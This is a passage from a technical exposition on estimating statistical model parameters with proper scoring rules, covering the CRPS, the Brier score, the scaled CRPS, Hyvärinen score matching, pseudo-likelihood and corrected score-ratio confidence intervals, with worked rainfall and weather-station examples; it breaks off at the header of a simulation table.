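The CRPS is not separable, but its gradient is easy to bound. Differentiating under the integral gives

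|s(y, θ)| ≤ 2 ∫ |∂F_θ(x)/∂θ| dx,

and the right side does not depend on y. It is finite for the location and scale of any distribution with a finite mean. For exponential waiting times with mean θ, for example, the CRPS has s = 3/2 − 2(1 + y/θ)e^(−y/θ), which always lies between −1/2 and 3/2. The efficiency in that model is 27/29, or 93%.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, define robustness differently, calling a score robust if the score itself is bounded in y. The CRPS is not robust by this definition, since it falls in proportion to the outcome's distance from the forecast. The definition is sensible for ranking forecasts, where one terrible score can dominate an average, but only the gradient matters for estimation. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial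 statistics*, nevertheless use the bounded-score test to judge estimators and conclude that the CRPS is not robust. This conclusion is wrong for a normal mean but right for their spatial models, though for another reason. They forecast each location from its neighbours, so an outlier also enters the forecasts for nearby locations, and the gradient of those forecasts grows with the outlier. Ordinary regression has the same weakness, because the CRPS gradient for a slope, x(2Φ(z) − 1), is bounded in y but not in x.

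### One sample with an outlier

For the earlier example of five days with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm of rain, all three scores estimate the mean at 10 mm when σ is fixed at 2 mm. We now add a sixth reading, keeping σ the same.

| Sixth reading | Log score | CRPS | Density power, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | 10.67 | 10.58 | 10.48 |
| 18 mm | 11.33 | 10.64 | 10.04 |
| 30 mm | 13.33 | 10.64 | 10.00 |
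| 300 mm | 58.33 | 10.64 | 10.00 |

The influence function predicts a maximum shift of 1.77 × 2/6 = 0.59 mm for the CRPS, close to the actual 0.64 mm.

The differences are larger if σ is also unknown. With a sixth reading of 30 mm, the maximum likelihood estimate of σ rises from 1.4 to 7.6 mm, which makes the forecast far too wide for the five ordinary days. The CRPS estimate rises from 1.6 to 2.7 mm, and the density power estimate from 1.6 to 1.7 mm.

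The density power score has two drawbacks. With a reading of 30 mm and σ fixed, the average score has a second, lower peak near 30 mm, and an optimiser that starts there will converge to that peak. Starting from the median avoids the problem in this sample. More seriously, the score can't distinguish a genuine cloudburst from a faulty gauge, so the fit discards both readings, even though an engineer who designs flood defences may need the one from the cloudburst.

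### Logistic regression fitted with the Brier score

In logistic regression with one slope β and no intercept, the probability of a 1 at covariate value x is π = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). The estimating functions are

u = (y − π)x for the log score, and s = 2π(1 − π)(y − π)x for the Brier score.

The Brier score therefore multiplies each observation's contribution by 2π(1 − π), which is small when the model is confident. Write w = π(1 − π), the variance of y at a given x. Taking expectations over y and then averaging over x gives

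I = E[w x²], K = 2E[w² x²] and J = 4E[w³ x²].

Suppose β = 1 and x equals 1 or 3 equally often. At x = 1, π = 0.731 and w = 0.197. At x = 3, π = 0.953 and w = 0.045. Then I = 0.302, K = 0.0570 and J = 0.0169, and the efficiency is

K²/(J I) = 0.64.

With 200 observations, the standard error of the slope is 0.129 for maximum likelihood and 0.161 for the Brier score. The Brier score is less precise because observations at x = 3 carry two thirds of the information about the slope, but the Brier score gives each of them less than a quarter of the weight of an observation at x = 1. If x took only one value, all observations would have the same weight and both methods would give the same estimate.

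The efficiency loss does not always grow with the slope. At β = 0.5, the two weights are closer together and the efficiency is 97%. At β = 2, it is 83%, because nearly every outcome at x = 3 is then a 1 and those observations provide little information about the slope.

For yes/no outcomes, the Brier score is equivalent to the density power score with α = 1, so a smaller α offers a compromise between efficiency and resistance to outliers. In the example with β = 1, the efficiency is 95% at α = 0.25 and 83% at α = 0.5. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) extends the density power method to a wider class of regressions, including Poisson regression for counts, and also finds a negligible loss of efficiency for small α in the cases it considers.

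Fitting with the Brier score limits the effect of confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Suppose someone records a 0 by mistake at x = 10, where the model's probability of a 1 is 0.99995. Among 200 observations, this error moves the maximum likelihood slope by about −0.17 and the Brier slope by less than 0.0001. At x = 1, however, a false 0 has more influence on the Brier slope (−5.0) than on the maximum likelihood slope (−2.4), because the Brier fit relies more heavily on the observations near the middle.

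### Noisy observations and the CRPS

So far every normal observation has had the same σ. In many applications some outcomes are much harder to predict than others, and Bolin and Wallin show that the CRPS gives these outcomes too much weight. In their first example, two normal variables have standard deviations 0.1 and 1. An error of a given size relative to the standard deviation worsens the CRPS far more for the second variable, so a model that predicts the second well will tend to get the better overall score even if it is much worse on the first.

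The sensitivity K explains this. If the forecast mean is off by a small fraction t of σ, the divergence is about ½K(tσ)². For the log score, K = 1/σ², so the divergence is t²/2 at every σ. For the CRPS, K = 1/(σ√π), so the divergence is t²σ/(2√π), which is proportional to σ. Bolin and Wallin call a score *locally scale invariant* if, as with the log score, a small error measured in units of σ gives the same divergence at every σ. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) addresses the same issue for extreme rainfall at different locations.

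Bolin and Wallin leave the effect on parameter estimation open, but it is easy to calculate for a common mean. Suppose that half the observations have σ = 1 and half have σ = 10, and that the statistician knows which are which. For the CRPS, s = 2Φ(z) − 1 for every observation, so J = 1/3, and K is the average of 1/(σ√π), or 0.55/√π = 0.310. This gives G = 0.289. The Fisher information is the average of 1/σ², or 0.505, so the efficiency is 57%.

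With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.141 for maximum likelihood and 0.186 for the CRPS. Dropping the 50 noisy observations lowers the standard error for the CRPS to 0.145. The noisy observations contain a little information about the mean, but the CRPS gives them so much weight that including them makes the estimate worse. Squared error is much worse than the CRPS, with an efficiency of 4%.

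The remedy that Bolin and Wallin propose starts from another formula for the CRPS. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS(P, y) = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − y|.

Their *scaled CRPS* divides the error by the forecast's own spread:

SCRPS(P, y) = −E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ log E|X − X′|.

The logarithm penalises forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, which division alone would reward. Bolin and Wallin prove that the resulting score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It uses the same two expectations as the CRPS, so simulated draws are enough to estimate it too. Unlike the CRPS, it is undefined for a forecast that puts all its probability on a single value, because the spread in the denominator is then zero.

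For a normal forecast, the gradient of the scaled CRPS with respect to μ is √π(2Φ(z) − 1)/(2σ). The extra factor 1/σ gives noisy observations less weight, and in the example with a common mean the efficiency returns to 3/π, or 95%. The gradient with respect to σ is

[√π z(2Φ(z) − 1) − 1]/(2σ).

When all observations have the same σ, the scaled CRPS has an efficiency of 94% for the standard deviation, compared with 81% for the CRPS. But its gradient grows in proportion to |z|, so its estimate of σ lacks the protection against outliers that the CRPS provides.

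Bolin and Wallin's simulation of a volatile time series agrees with these calculations. They generated 500 series of 600 observations whose standard deviation was σ_Y times a randomly varying factor, and checked how often each score preferred the true σ_Y to values somewhat above and below it. The scaled CRPS and the log score performed almost identically, and the CRPS did considerably worse. The logarithm of the varying factor has a variance of 2.56, so the large-sample efficiency of the CRPS for estimating σ_Y is 0.81 × e^(−2.56), or about 6%, compared with 94% for the scaled CRPS.

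Ólafsdóttir and colleagues compared the scores as estimators for a spatial model, fitting it by forecasting each location from all the others. For the logarithm of a parameter that controls the size of the variations, they report standard deviations of 0.44 for maximum likelihood, 0.47 for the log score of these forecasts, 0.64 for the scaled CRPS and 2.2 for the CRPS. These figures are rough because J and K were estimated by simulation. For a second parameter, the log score even had a smaller standard deviation than maximum likelihood, which is impossible in large samples. Still, the gap between the CRPS and the scaled CRPS is too large to dismiss. The order changed when the data contained outliers. The most resistant score was then a version of the CRPS that adds no further penalty once an error exceeds a fixed size, though its standard deviation on clean data was 3.4.

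Sometimes large-scale observations should count for more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. In their analysis of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS. A planner who cares about the total number of pedestrians may want those segments to dominate the score, but someone comparing models of how street layout affects walking probably does not.

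### What estimation error costs a forecaster

When the model is well specified and the sample is large, fitting it with the CRPS is a mistake, even for a meteorologist whose employer grades forecasts by the CRPS.

Let K be the sensitivity matrix of the score that grades the forecasts, and let θ̂ be any estimate with mean close to θ₀ and variance matrix V/n. Near the truth, the divergence is approximately

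½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ K (θ̂ − θ₀).

The expected value of this quadratic form is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of K times the variance matrix. The expected score lost through estimation error is therefore about

tr(KV)/(2n).

K depends only on the score used to grade the forecasts, and V = G⁻¹ only on the score used to fit the model. Maximum likelihood has V = I⁻¹, and for any other proper score V − I⁻¹ is positive semidefinite. K is also positive semidefinite, because a divergence is never negative. The trace of the product of two such matrices cannot be negative, so replacing I⁻¹ by another V cannot reduce the expected loss. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the best expected value of any smooth proper score, including the CRPS and the Brier score.

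For a normal model with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, estimation error raises the expected CRPS by 0.353σ/n after a maximum likelihood fit to n observations, and by 0.383σ/n after a CRPS fit. For rainfall with σ = 20 mm and n = 100, the increases are 0.071 and 0.077 mm. The difference hardly matters, since rainfall is random and even a forecaster who knew its true distribution would have an average CRPS of 11.3 mm.

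With a single parameter, the ratio of the two losses is one over the efficiency, whichever score is used to measure them. In the common-mean example, the loss in expected CRPS is therefore 75% larger when fitting with the CRPS than when fitting by maximum likelihood. In the logistic example with β = 1, the loss in expected Brier score is 56% larger when fitting with the Brier score than when fitting by maximum likelihood.

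By definition, the CRPS fit has the best average CRPS on the data used for fitting, so a forecaster has to compare the methods on new data. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with fitting by the root score, their name for a compromise between the CRPS and its scaled version. Parameters fitted with the root score outperformed maximum likelihood in cross-validation on the training data, but there was essentially no difference on separate test data.

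Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for amounts above a high threshold, to extreme rainfall. They minimised the integrated squared gap between the model's distribution function and the observed one, which is equivalent to a CRPS fit. With this method they won the preliminary round of a forecasting challenge against ten other teams. However, they cautiously recommend maximum likelihood, which was more accurate in their simulations.

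The argument holds only for a large sample and a correct model. In small samples the quadratic approximation can be poor, and if the model is wrong, the ranking can reverse. For example, when Ólafsdóttir and colleagues added outliers to the training data, the root-score fit gave better forecasts than maximum likelihood, and its advantage grew with the size of the outliers.

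## Models whose likelihood cannot be computed

Maximum likelihood requires computing the likelihood. In many models of networks, images and spatial data, the formula for the density contains a factor that nobody can calculate. Some proper scores can be computed without that factor.

### The normalising constant

Suppose several weather stations each report wet (y_i = 1) or dry (y_i = −1), and neighbouring stations tend to agree. A simple model gives the whole pattern y the probability

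p_θ(y) = exp(θ T(y)) / Z(θ),

where T(y) is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. The *normalising constant* Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ T(y)) over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three stations in a line have eight patterns. Two of them have T = 2, four have T = 0 and two have T = −2, so

Z(θ) = 2e^(2θ) + 4 + 2e^(−2θ).

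At θ = 0.5 this is 10.17, and the probability that all three stations are wet is e/10.17 = 0.267.

With 100 stations, the sum has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns. A computer that added a billion terms a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish it. Shortcuts exist for some networks, such as lines and small grids, but not in general. For continuous outcomes the sum becomes an integral, which can be just as hard to compute in many dimensions.

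The statistician cannot leave Z out. The log score is θT(y) − log Z(θ), and without the second term it would rise without limit as θ grows whenever T(y) is positive. The gradient of the log score is T(y) minus the expected value of T under the model, which is a sum over the same patterns as Z. Dawid and Musio point out that the Brier score and the other separable Bregman scores have the same problem.

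### The Hyvärinen score

For continuous outcomes, Aapo Hyvärinen proposed a solution in 2005. It uses the slope of the log density,

r_P(y) = d/dy log p(y).

If p(y) = f(y)/Z, then log p(y) = log f(y) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on y, it disappears when we differentiate with respect to y. Statisticians sometimes call this slope a "score", which is why the method has the name *score matching*. It looks for the model whose slope is closest to the true one, as measured by the divergence

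d(P, Q) = ½ ∫ q (r_P − r_Q)² dy.

The true slope r_Q is unknown, but multiplying out gives

½ ∫ q r_P² dy − ∫ q r_P r_Q dy + ½ ∫ q r_Q² dy.

The first term is the mean of ½r_P(Y)², which a sample average can estimate. The third does not involve the model. In the middle term, q r_Q equals q′, because r_Q = q′/q, and integration by parts gives

∫ q′ r_P dy = [q r_P] − ∫ q r_P′ dy.

The square bracket is the difference between the values of q r_P at the two ends of the outcome range. If it is zero, the middle term of the divergence equals the mean of r_P′(Y), which a sample average can also estimate. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising the expected value of the *Hyvärinen score*,

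S(P, y) = −r_P′(y) − ½ r_P(y)².

For an outcome with several components, the gradient of log p replaces the slope, and the sum of the second derivatives replaces r_P′.

The divergence is zero only if the two slopes agree wherever the true density is positive. If that region is a single interval, the two log densities can differ only by a constant, and the constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The score is therefore strictly proper for densities that are positive on the whole interval, provided the boundary terms vanish.

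For a normal distribution the slope is −(y − μ)/σ² and its derivative is −1/σ², so

S(P, y) = 1/σ² − (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴).

The average score is highest when μ is the sample mean. If v is 1/σ² and V is the average squared deviation from the sample mean, the average score at that μ is v − ½Vv², which is highest when v = 1/V, so σ² = V. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, so the Hyvärinen score loses no efficiency in this model, but it also gives no protection against outliers.

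The estimates no longer agree when observations share a mean but have different known standard deviations. Maximum likelihood weights each observation by 1/σ². The Hyvärinen score weights it by 1/σ⁴, which gives noisy observations too little weight, while the CRPS gives them too much. If half the observations have σ = 1 and half have σ = 2, the Hyvärinen score is 89% efficient.

Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, give an example where the constant matters. Outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, but an outcome y enters the data only with probability k(y). The density of the recorded values is proportional to k(y) exp(−(y − θ)²/2), and for most functions k its normalising constant has no closed form. The Hyvärinen estimate of θ is nevertheless just the average of

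y_i − (log k)′(y_i).

Suppose an instrument tends to miss low values, recording a value y with probability k(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Then (log k)′(y) = 1 − k(y), so the method reduces each recorded value by the probability that the instrument would have missed it. If θ = 0, the recorded values and the subtracted probabilities both average 0.41, so their differences average 0, the true value of θ. The variance of the estimate is 1.2066/n, compared with 1.2059/n for maximum likelihood, so avoiding the integral barely increases it here.

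If p is proportional to exp(θF(y)), the log density is linear in θ, apart from the normalizing constant. Its slope in y is θF′(y), so the score is quadratic in θ and the estimate has a closed form, −ΣF″(y_i)/ΣF′(y_i)². With several parameters, the statistician solves a set of linear equations.

### What can go wrong at the boundary

For the Hyvärinen score to be proper, the boundary terms of the forecast and the truth only have to cancel. Parry and colleagues give the condition that

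q(y) [r_P(y) − r_Q(y)] → 0

at both ends of the outcome range, for every P and Q in the model. Normal distributions satisfy it, because the density falls much faster than the slopes grow. Waghmare and Ziegel state a stricter condition, that the slope itself tends to zero far from the origin, which would rule normal distributions out.

Exponential waiting times fail the test because the density is positive at y = 0 and the slope of the log density there differs between values of θ. With mean θ, that slope is −1/θ at every positive y, so the Hyvärinen score is −1/(2θ²), which does not depend on the data and keeps rising as θ grows.

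Taking logarithms of the waiting times removes the boundary, since log y can be any real number. Parry and colleagues express the resulting score in terms of the original density. For the exponential model, it gives the estimate

Σy_i² / (2Σy_i),

which is half the weighted least-squares estimate that converged to twice the true mean, so this one converges to the mean itself. Its efficiency is only 50%, however, compared with 93% for the CRPS. The exponential model has a simple normalising constant, so there is no reason to use the Hyvärinen score for it, but the example shows that the choice of scale affects the estimates.

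### Scores that use only the density near the outcome

The log score is essentially the only proper score that depends on the forecast density solely through its value at the outcome. The Hyvärinen score also uses the first two derivatives of the density there. Parry and colleagues constructed proper scores that use the density and its first m derivatives at the outcome for every even m, and showed that none exist for odd m.

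Subject to conditions on the boundary and on the set of distributions, every score of this type is a multiple of the log score plus a *key local score*. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves a key local score unchanged. A score of this type can therefore be computed without the normalising constant only if it contains no log score.

The construction of key local scores resembles the tangent construction for ordinary proper scores. It starts with a function of the density and its first t derivatives that doubles when all its arguments double. Integration by parts then differentiates up to t more times, so the resulting score can use as many as 2t derivatives of the density. The score is proper if the function has the right curvature and the boundary terms vanish. If the highest derivative in the score cancels, a function with one derivative fewer would have given the same score, so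 the score's order drops by two and stays even.

With t = 1, one family of these scores, written as rewards, is

S(P, y) = −(k − 1) [r_P(y)^k + k r_P(y)^(k−2) r_P′(y)],

for even k. Setting k = 2 gives twice the Hyvärinen score. Setting k = 4 gives another score that needs no normalising constant, but it is a poor choice for a normal mean. With σ = 1 and z = y − μ, its estimating function is 12z³ − 24z, so K = 12, J = 1,008 and the efficiency is 1/7, or 14%. The cubic term also makes it more sensitive to outliers than maximum likelihood.

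### Two separated peaks

The proof of strict propriety required the true density to be positive on a single interval. If it is positive on two separate intervals, matching slopes determines the shape of the density on each interval but not the probability that each contains. A density that is very small but not zero between two peaks causes nearly the same problem.

Consider a mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −a and a, where the only unknown is the weight w of the left one. Near either peak, one component dominates and the slope of the log density hardly depends on w. The weight affects the slope only in the gap, where there are almost no observations. Maximum likelihood in effect counts the observations around each peak. For a true weight of 0.5 and 10,000 observations, the large-sample formulas give these results:

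| Means of the two peaks | Efficiency of the Hyvärinen score | Standard error of w, Hyvärinen | Standard error of w, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 60% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| ±2 | 11% | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| ±3 | 0.7% | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| ±4 | 0.02% | 0.37 | 0.005 |

A standard error of 0.37 is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, connect this loss to a general measure of how well connected a distribution is. The *Poincaré constant* is the smallest C for which

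Var f(Y) ≤ C E[f′(Y)²]

holds for every smooth function f. Take a function that equals −1 around the left peak and 1 around the right one, and changes only in the gap. Its variance is close to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere that Y is likely to fall, so C must be very large. The same constant determines how long a random walk guided by the slope of the log density takes to move between the peaks. Distributions that are hard to sample from in this way are therefore also hard to learn by score matching.

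For example, when p is proportional to exp(θF(y)), the Fisher information is the variance of F(Y), and the sensitivity K of the Hyvärinen score is the mean of F′(Y)². The variance is at most the Poincaré constant times this mean. Koehler and colleagues use this inequality to bound the variance of the Hyvärinen estimates when the constant is small and F is smooth.

A large constant harms score matching only if the model has a parameter that depends on the gap between the peaks. Koehler and colleagues study a density proportional to exp(θF(y)), with F(y) = −(y − a)²(y + a)²/(8a²) and true value θ = 1, which has peaks at −a and a. If the model also includes a parameter that shifts probability from one peak to the other, the variance of score matching for some combination of the parameters is at least c·e^(a²/8) times that of maximum likelihood, for some c > 0. In simulations with 100,000 observations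 and a between 1 and 7, the error of score matching grew rapidly with a, while maximum likelihood remained accurate. Without the extra parameter, the two methods performed about equally well.

They also trained a neural network with 2,048 hidden units to match the slopes of a two-peaked mixture. When the peaks were far apart, the network learned the shape of each almost perfectly but gave them the wrong weights. The score was still close to its best possible value, so the mistake was not visible in the score. Adding noise to the data fills in the gap between the peaks, which was one motivation for the training method behind diffusion models.

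Score matching can be inefficient even when the density has a single peak. Koehler and colleagues also fitted such a density, proportional to exp(−θ₀y²/2 − θ₁ sin(ωy)), and found that score matching became steadily less accurate as ω increased, while maximum likelihood did not. The estimating function for θ₀ contains the term θ₁ωy cos(ωy), so its noise grows in proportion to ω while its sensitivity to θ₀ stays roughly the same.

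Like any other proper score, the Hyvärinen score is fully efficient only if it leads to the same estimating equation as maximum likelihood, as *The geometry of Stein's method of moments* (2026) confirms. The normal distribution meets this condition, and the model for the instrument that misses low values comes very close to doing so.

Matching slopes at many noise levels and combining the results can recover the lost precision. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) studies data in which each observation comes from one of several regression lines, without a label showing which. If a quantity set by the noise schedule shrinks faster than 1/n, the difference between the score matching and maximum likelihood estimates is negligible compared with their random error. The results for two peaks concern matching at a single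 noise level, so they are consistent with this finding.

*Stein's unbiased risk estimate and Hyvärinen's score matching* (2025) studies signals that have an unknown distribution and are observed with normal noise. Its bounds imply that the average squared error in the fitted slope falls as 1/n, up to powers of log n. This error is the one that matters for removing noise, because when the noise has variance 1, the best guess of the signal behind an observation y is y + r_Q(y). Estimating how often each kind of signal occurs takes more than an accurate slope, as the network with the wrong weights shows.

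### Scoring a joint distribution in parts

Another way to avoid the normalising constant is to score parts of the joint distribution that do not contain it. If P_k is the forecast for part k of the data, a *composite score* adds up the scores of the parts:

S(P, y) = Σ S_k(P_k, y_k).

A part can be one variable, a pair of variables, or one variable given others. If every S_k is proper, the true distribution gives the best expected score for every part, and so for the sum. According to Dawid and Musio, the sum is strictly proper if each S_k is strictly proper and the distributions of the parts determine the joint distribution. To estimate parameters within a model, it is enough that different parameter values give different distributions for at least one part.

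Suppose rainfall at two stations follows a joint normal distribution with known means and variances and unknown correlation ρ. Scoring separate forecasts for each station cannot identify ρ, because neither station's own distribution depends on it. Scoring forecasts for the first station given the rainfall at the second does identify ρ, because the mean of those forecasts depends on it.

Julian Besag's *pseudo-likelihood*, from 1975, is the sum of the log scores for each variable given all the others. For the wet and dry stations, let m_i be the number of wet neighbours of station i minus the number of dry ones. Then

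P(station i is wet | all other stations) = 1/(1 + exp(−2θm_i)).

The constant Z cancels because this probability compares only two patterns, which differ at station i. Fitting the model becomes a logistic regression with 2m_i as the covariate, and 100 stations require 100 terms instead of 10³⁰. For three stations in a line with θ = 0.5, where we can also compute the likelihood, pseudo-likelihood is 92% efficient. Replacing the log score with the Brier score gives Hyvärinen's *ratio matching*, which he proposed in 2007 for yes/no variables.

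Pseudo-likelihood uses only ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring patterns. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) generalises this idea with a discrete counterpart of the result for derivatives. It shows that, if the definition of neighbours meets certain conditions, any proper score that uses only the probabilities of the observed outcome and its neighbours is a positive combination of the log score and a score that does not need the normalising constant.

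Conditional distributions do not always determine the joint distribution. If two stations always agree, each one's weather determines the other's, whether it rains often or rarely. When every pattern has positive probability, the conditional distributions do determine the joint one, but strong dependence can still make estimates poor. Koehler and colleagues prove a bound for pseudo-likelihood that parallels their bound for score matching. In place of the random walk, it uses a sampler that redraws one variable at a time. When dependence is strong, this sampler takes very long to move from a mostly wet pattern to a mostly dry one.

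For some models, score matching and pseudo-likelihood give the same estimates. Dawid and Musio consider a chain of normal variables with mean zero in which each value depends only on its two neighbours. The likelihood contains a determinant that is a complicated function of the parameters. Both methods reduce to a regression of each value on the sum of its neighbours. If the fitted coefficient is 0.5 or more in absolute value, it is outside the range the model allows and the estimate does not exist.

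### Pairs of observations in time series

Pairwise likelihood adds the log scores for the joint distributions of pairs of variables. *Comparisons of Hyvärinen and pairwise estimators in two simple linear time series models* compares it with the Hyvärinen score in two models where maximum likelihood is also feasible. In the autoregressive model, each value is φ times the previous value plus new noise. In the moving average model, each value is the new noise plus α times the previous noise. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, both known.

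For each parameter value, the simulation used 1,000 data sets, each containing 200 independent series of length 50. The pairwise method used only consecutive observations. All the methods gave average estimates close to the true values, but their efficiencies differed widely.

| True φ or α | Autoregressive, pairwise | Autoregressive, Hyvärinen | Moving average, pairwise | Moving average, Hyvärinen |
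|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 78% | 59% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 51% | 28% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 26% | 17% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 7% | 11% | 73% |

Consecutive pairs work well for the autoregressive model because each value depends on the past only through the previous value. In the moving average model, these pairs provide information only about the variance and the covariance between neighbours, while maximum likelihood also uses patterns across more than two values.

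For a long autoregressive series, we can calculate the loss from the Hyvärinen score exactly. Per time step, K = 2, J = 4 + 8φ² and the Fisher information is 1/(1 − φ²), so the efficiency is

(1 − φ²)/(1 + 2φ²).

This gives 50% at φ = 0.5 and 7% at φ = 0.9, as in the simulation. When φ is near 1, the series makes long excursions from zero, which provide a lot of information about φ for maximum likelihood to use. The Hyvärinen score depends mainly on how each value differs from its neighbours, and these differences stay small during an excursion.

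The study also applied the Hyvärinen score to the matrix of sums of squares and products over the 200 series. Although this matrix is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information in the data about the parameter, the score used that information poorly. Efficiency was lower throughout, at 3% for φ = 0.9 and 55% for α = 0.9.

### Forecasting each location from the others

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues fit spatial models by forecasting each location from all the others, which in effect extends pseudo-likelihood to any proper score. Their main reason is speed. In a *Gaussian Markov random field*, each location depends directly on only a few neighbours, and the inverse of the covariance matrix consists mostly of zeros. The mean and variance of each forecast follow directly from this inverse. Maximum likelihood also requires the determinant of this inverse, which is the slowest part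 of the calculation. For n locations on a map, the computation for one evaluation grows in proportion to n for the leave-one-out score and n^(3/2) for the likelihood.

In simulations with 435 locations and 10 independent fields per data set, repeated 300 times, most of the leave-one-out fits took about a third as long as maximum likelihood. Leave-one-out fitting with the log score also lost little accuracy, with an efficiency of 84% to 90% for the parameter that controls the size of the variations. When the observations contained measurement error, leave-one-out fitting saved only a fifth to a third of the time, because each location then depends on many others.

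The time saved was much larger for real data. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues modelled average July temperatures from 1940 to 2023 at 30,371 points covering the contiguous United States, using data from a reconstruction of past weather. Maximum likelihood took 1.53 hours, while the leave-one-out fit with the root score took 49 seconds. The faster fit also predicted left-out temperatures better, with a typical error of 0.216 degrees instead of 0.264.

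That comparison favours the leave-one-out fit, because its parameters were chosen to predict those same temperatures. The two fits also give very different estimates of the distance over which temperatures are correlated: about 3 degrees of latitude or longitude for maximum likelihood, and over 1,000 degrees, several times the distance around the Earth, for leave-one-out. Forecasts from close neighbours reveal little about correlation over long distances, so the fitted model may fill in a missing temperature well but still be badly wrong about the climate of a whole region. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues call the model unrealistic for these data and use it mainly to demonstrate the method's speed.

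## Simulations of confidence intervals and tests

The formula K⁻¹JK⁻¹/n is used to compute a *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true parameter in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so statisticians test how well the intervals work with 10 or 30 observations. They simulate thousands of data sets from known parameters and count how often the interval contains the true value, which is called its *coverage*. The same count shows how often a 5% test wrongly rejects the true value, because the test rejects a value exactly when it lies outside the 95% interval.

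### Three ways to build an interval

Let S(θ) be the total score of all n observations and s(θ) its gradient. With one parameter, three common statistics measure how badly a value θ fits the data. The *Wald statistic*, n(θ̂ − θ)²K²/J, is the squared distance between θ and the estimate θ̂, measured in standard errors. The *gradient statistic*, s(θ)²/(nJ), measures how far the total gradient at θ is from zero. The *score ratio*, 2{S(θ̂) − S(θ)}, is twice the score lost by using θ instead of θ̂.

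In large samples, the Wald and gradient statistics at the true parameter approximately follow a *chi-squared distribution* with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. This square is below 3.84 with probability 95%, so the 95% confidence interval consists of all θ for which the statistic is at most 3.84.

A Wald interval is always symmetric around the estimate, so an interval for a correlation can extend above 1. Dawid and colleagues note that gradient statistics are often numerically unstable. With the density power score, for example, the gradient for a normal mean tends to zero as the mean moves away from the data, so the interval includes values far from all the data. The score ratio avoids both problems but needs a correction.

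### Correcting the score ratio

At θ̂ the gradient of the total score is zero and its slope is about −nK, so at the true value θ₀ the score ratio is approximately

nK(θ̂ − θ₀)².

The error θ̂ − θ₀ has variance J/(nK²), so the ratio behaves like J/K times a squared standard normal variable. With the log score and a correct model, J equals K and the ratio is the likelihood ratio statistic. For other scores, Dawid and colleagues divide the ratio by J/K before comparing it with 3.84.

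For a normal mean fitted with the CRPS, J = 1/3 and K = 1/(σ√π), so J/K = σ√π/3 = 0.59σ. This ratio depends on the units. If rainfall has a standard deviation of 20 mm, the ratio is 11.8, and an uncorrected 95% interval covers the true mean only 43% of the time. Recording the same rainfall in centimetres gives σ = 2, a ratio of 1.18 and 93% coverage. In metres, the uncorrected interval almost always covers the true mean.

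The earlier example of five days with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm of rain, with σ fixed at 2 mm, gives these 95% intervals for the mean:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Wald | 8.21 to 11.79 mm |
| Gradient | 8.29 to 11.71 mm |
| Score ratio, corrected | 8.28 to 11.72 mm |
| Score ratio, uncorrected, data in millimetres | 8.42 to 11.58 mm |
| Score ratio, uncorrected, data in centimetres | 4.2 to 15.8 mm |

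With several parameters, the score ratio is approximately n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀK(θ̂ − θ₀). In suitable coordinates, K is the identity matrix and the errors are uncorrelated, so this becomes a weighted sum of independent squared standard normal variables. The weights are the eigenvalues of JK⁻¹. Estimating both the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution with the CRPS gives weights of 0.59σ and 0.17σ, so dividing the ratio by a constant cannot make both weights 1.

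Dawid and colleagues consider two corrections. The simpler one divides the ratio by the average weight, which gives the statistic the right mean but not the right distribution. In the CRPS example, a nominal 95% region then covers 93.9% even in an infinitely large sample. The other correction multiplies the ratio by

s(θ)ᵀJ⁻¹s(θ) / s(θ)ᵀK⁻¹s(θ).

Near the true value, the score ratio is approximately s(θ)ᵀK⁻¹s(θ)/n. The factor's denominator cancels this and leaves the gradient statistic, which has the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. *Robust confidence distributions from proper scoring rules* (Ruli, Ventura and Musio, 2021) prints the factor without the inverses. With one parameter, that version would multiply the ratio by J/K instead of dividing by it.

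Often only one parameter, such as a slope, is of interest. The *profile* score ratio compares the best total score overall with the best total score when the slope is fixed at a given value. The correction divides it by the ratio of the slope's sandwich variance to the variance that K alone would imply.

### A simulation with correlated data

Dawid and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets, each with 30 independent vectors of 10 normal variables. The variables had mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation, 0.5 for every pair, was the only unknown parameter. The figures below are from the March 2014 preprint, which preceded the journal article by Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2016). The ratio intervals for the density power score include the correction.

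| Score | Coverage of 95% ratio interval | Coverage of 95% Wald interval | Effective number of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
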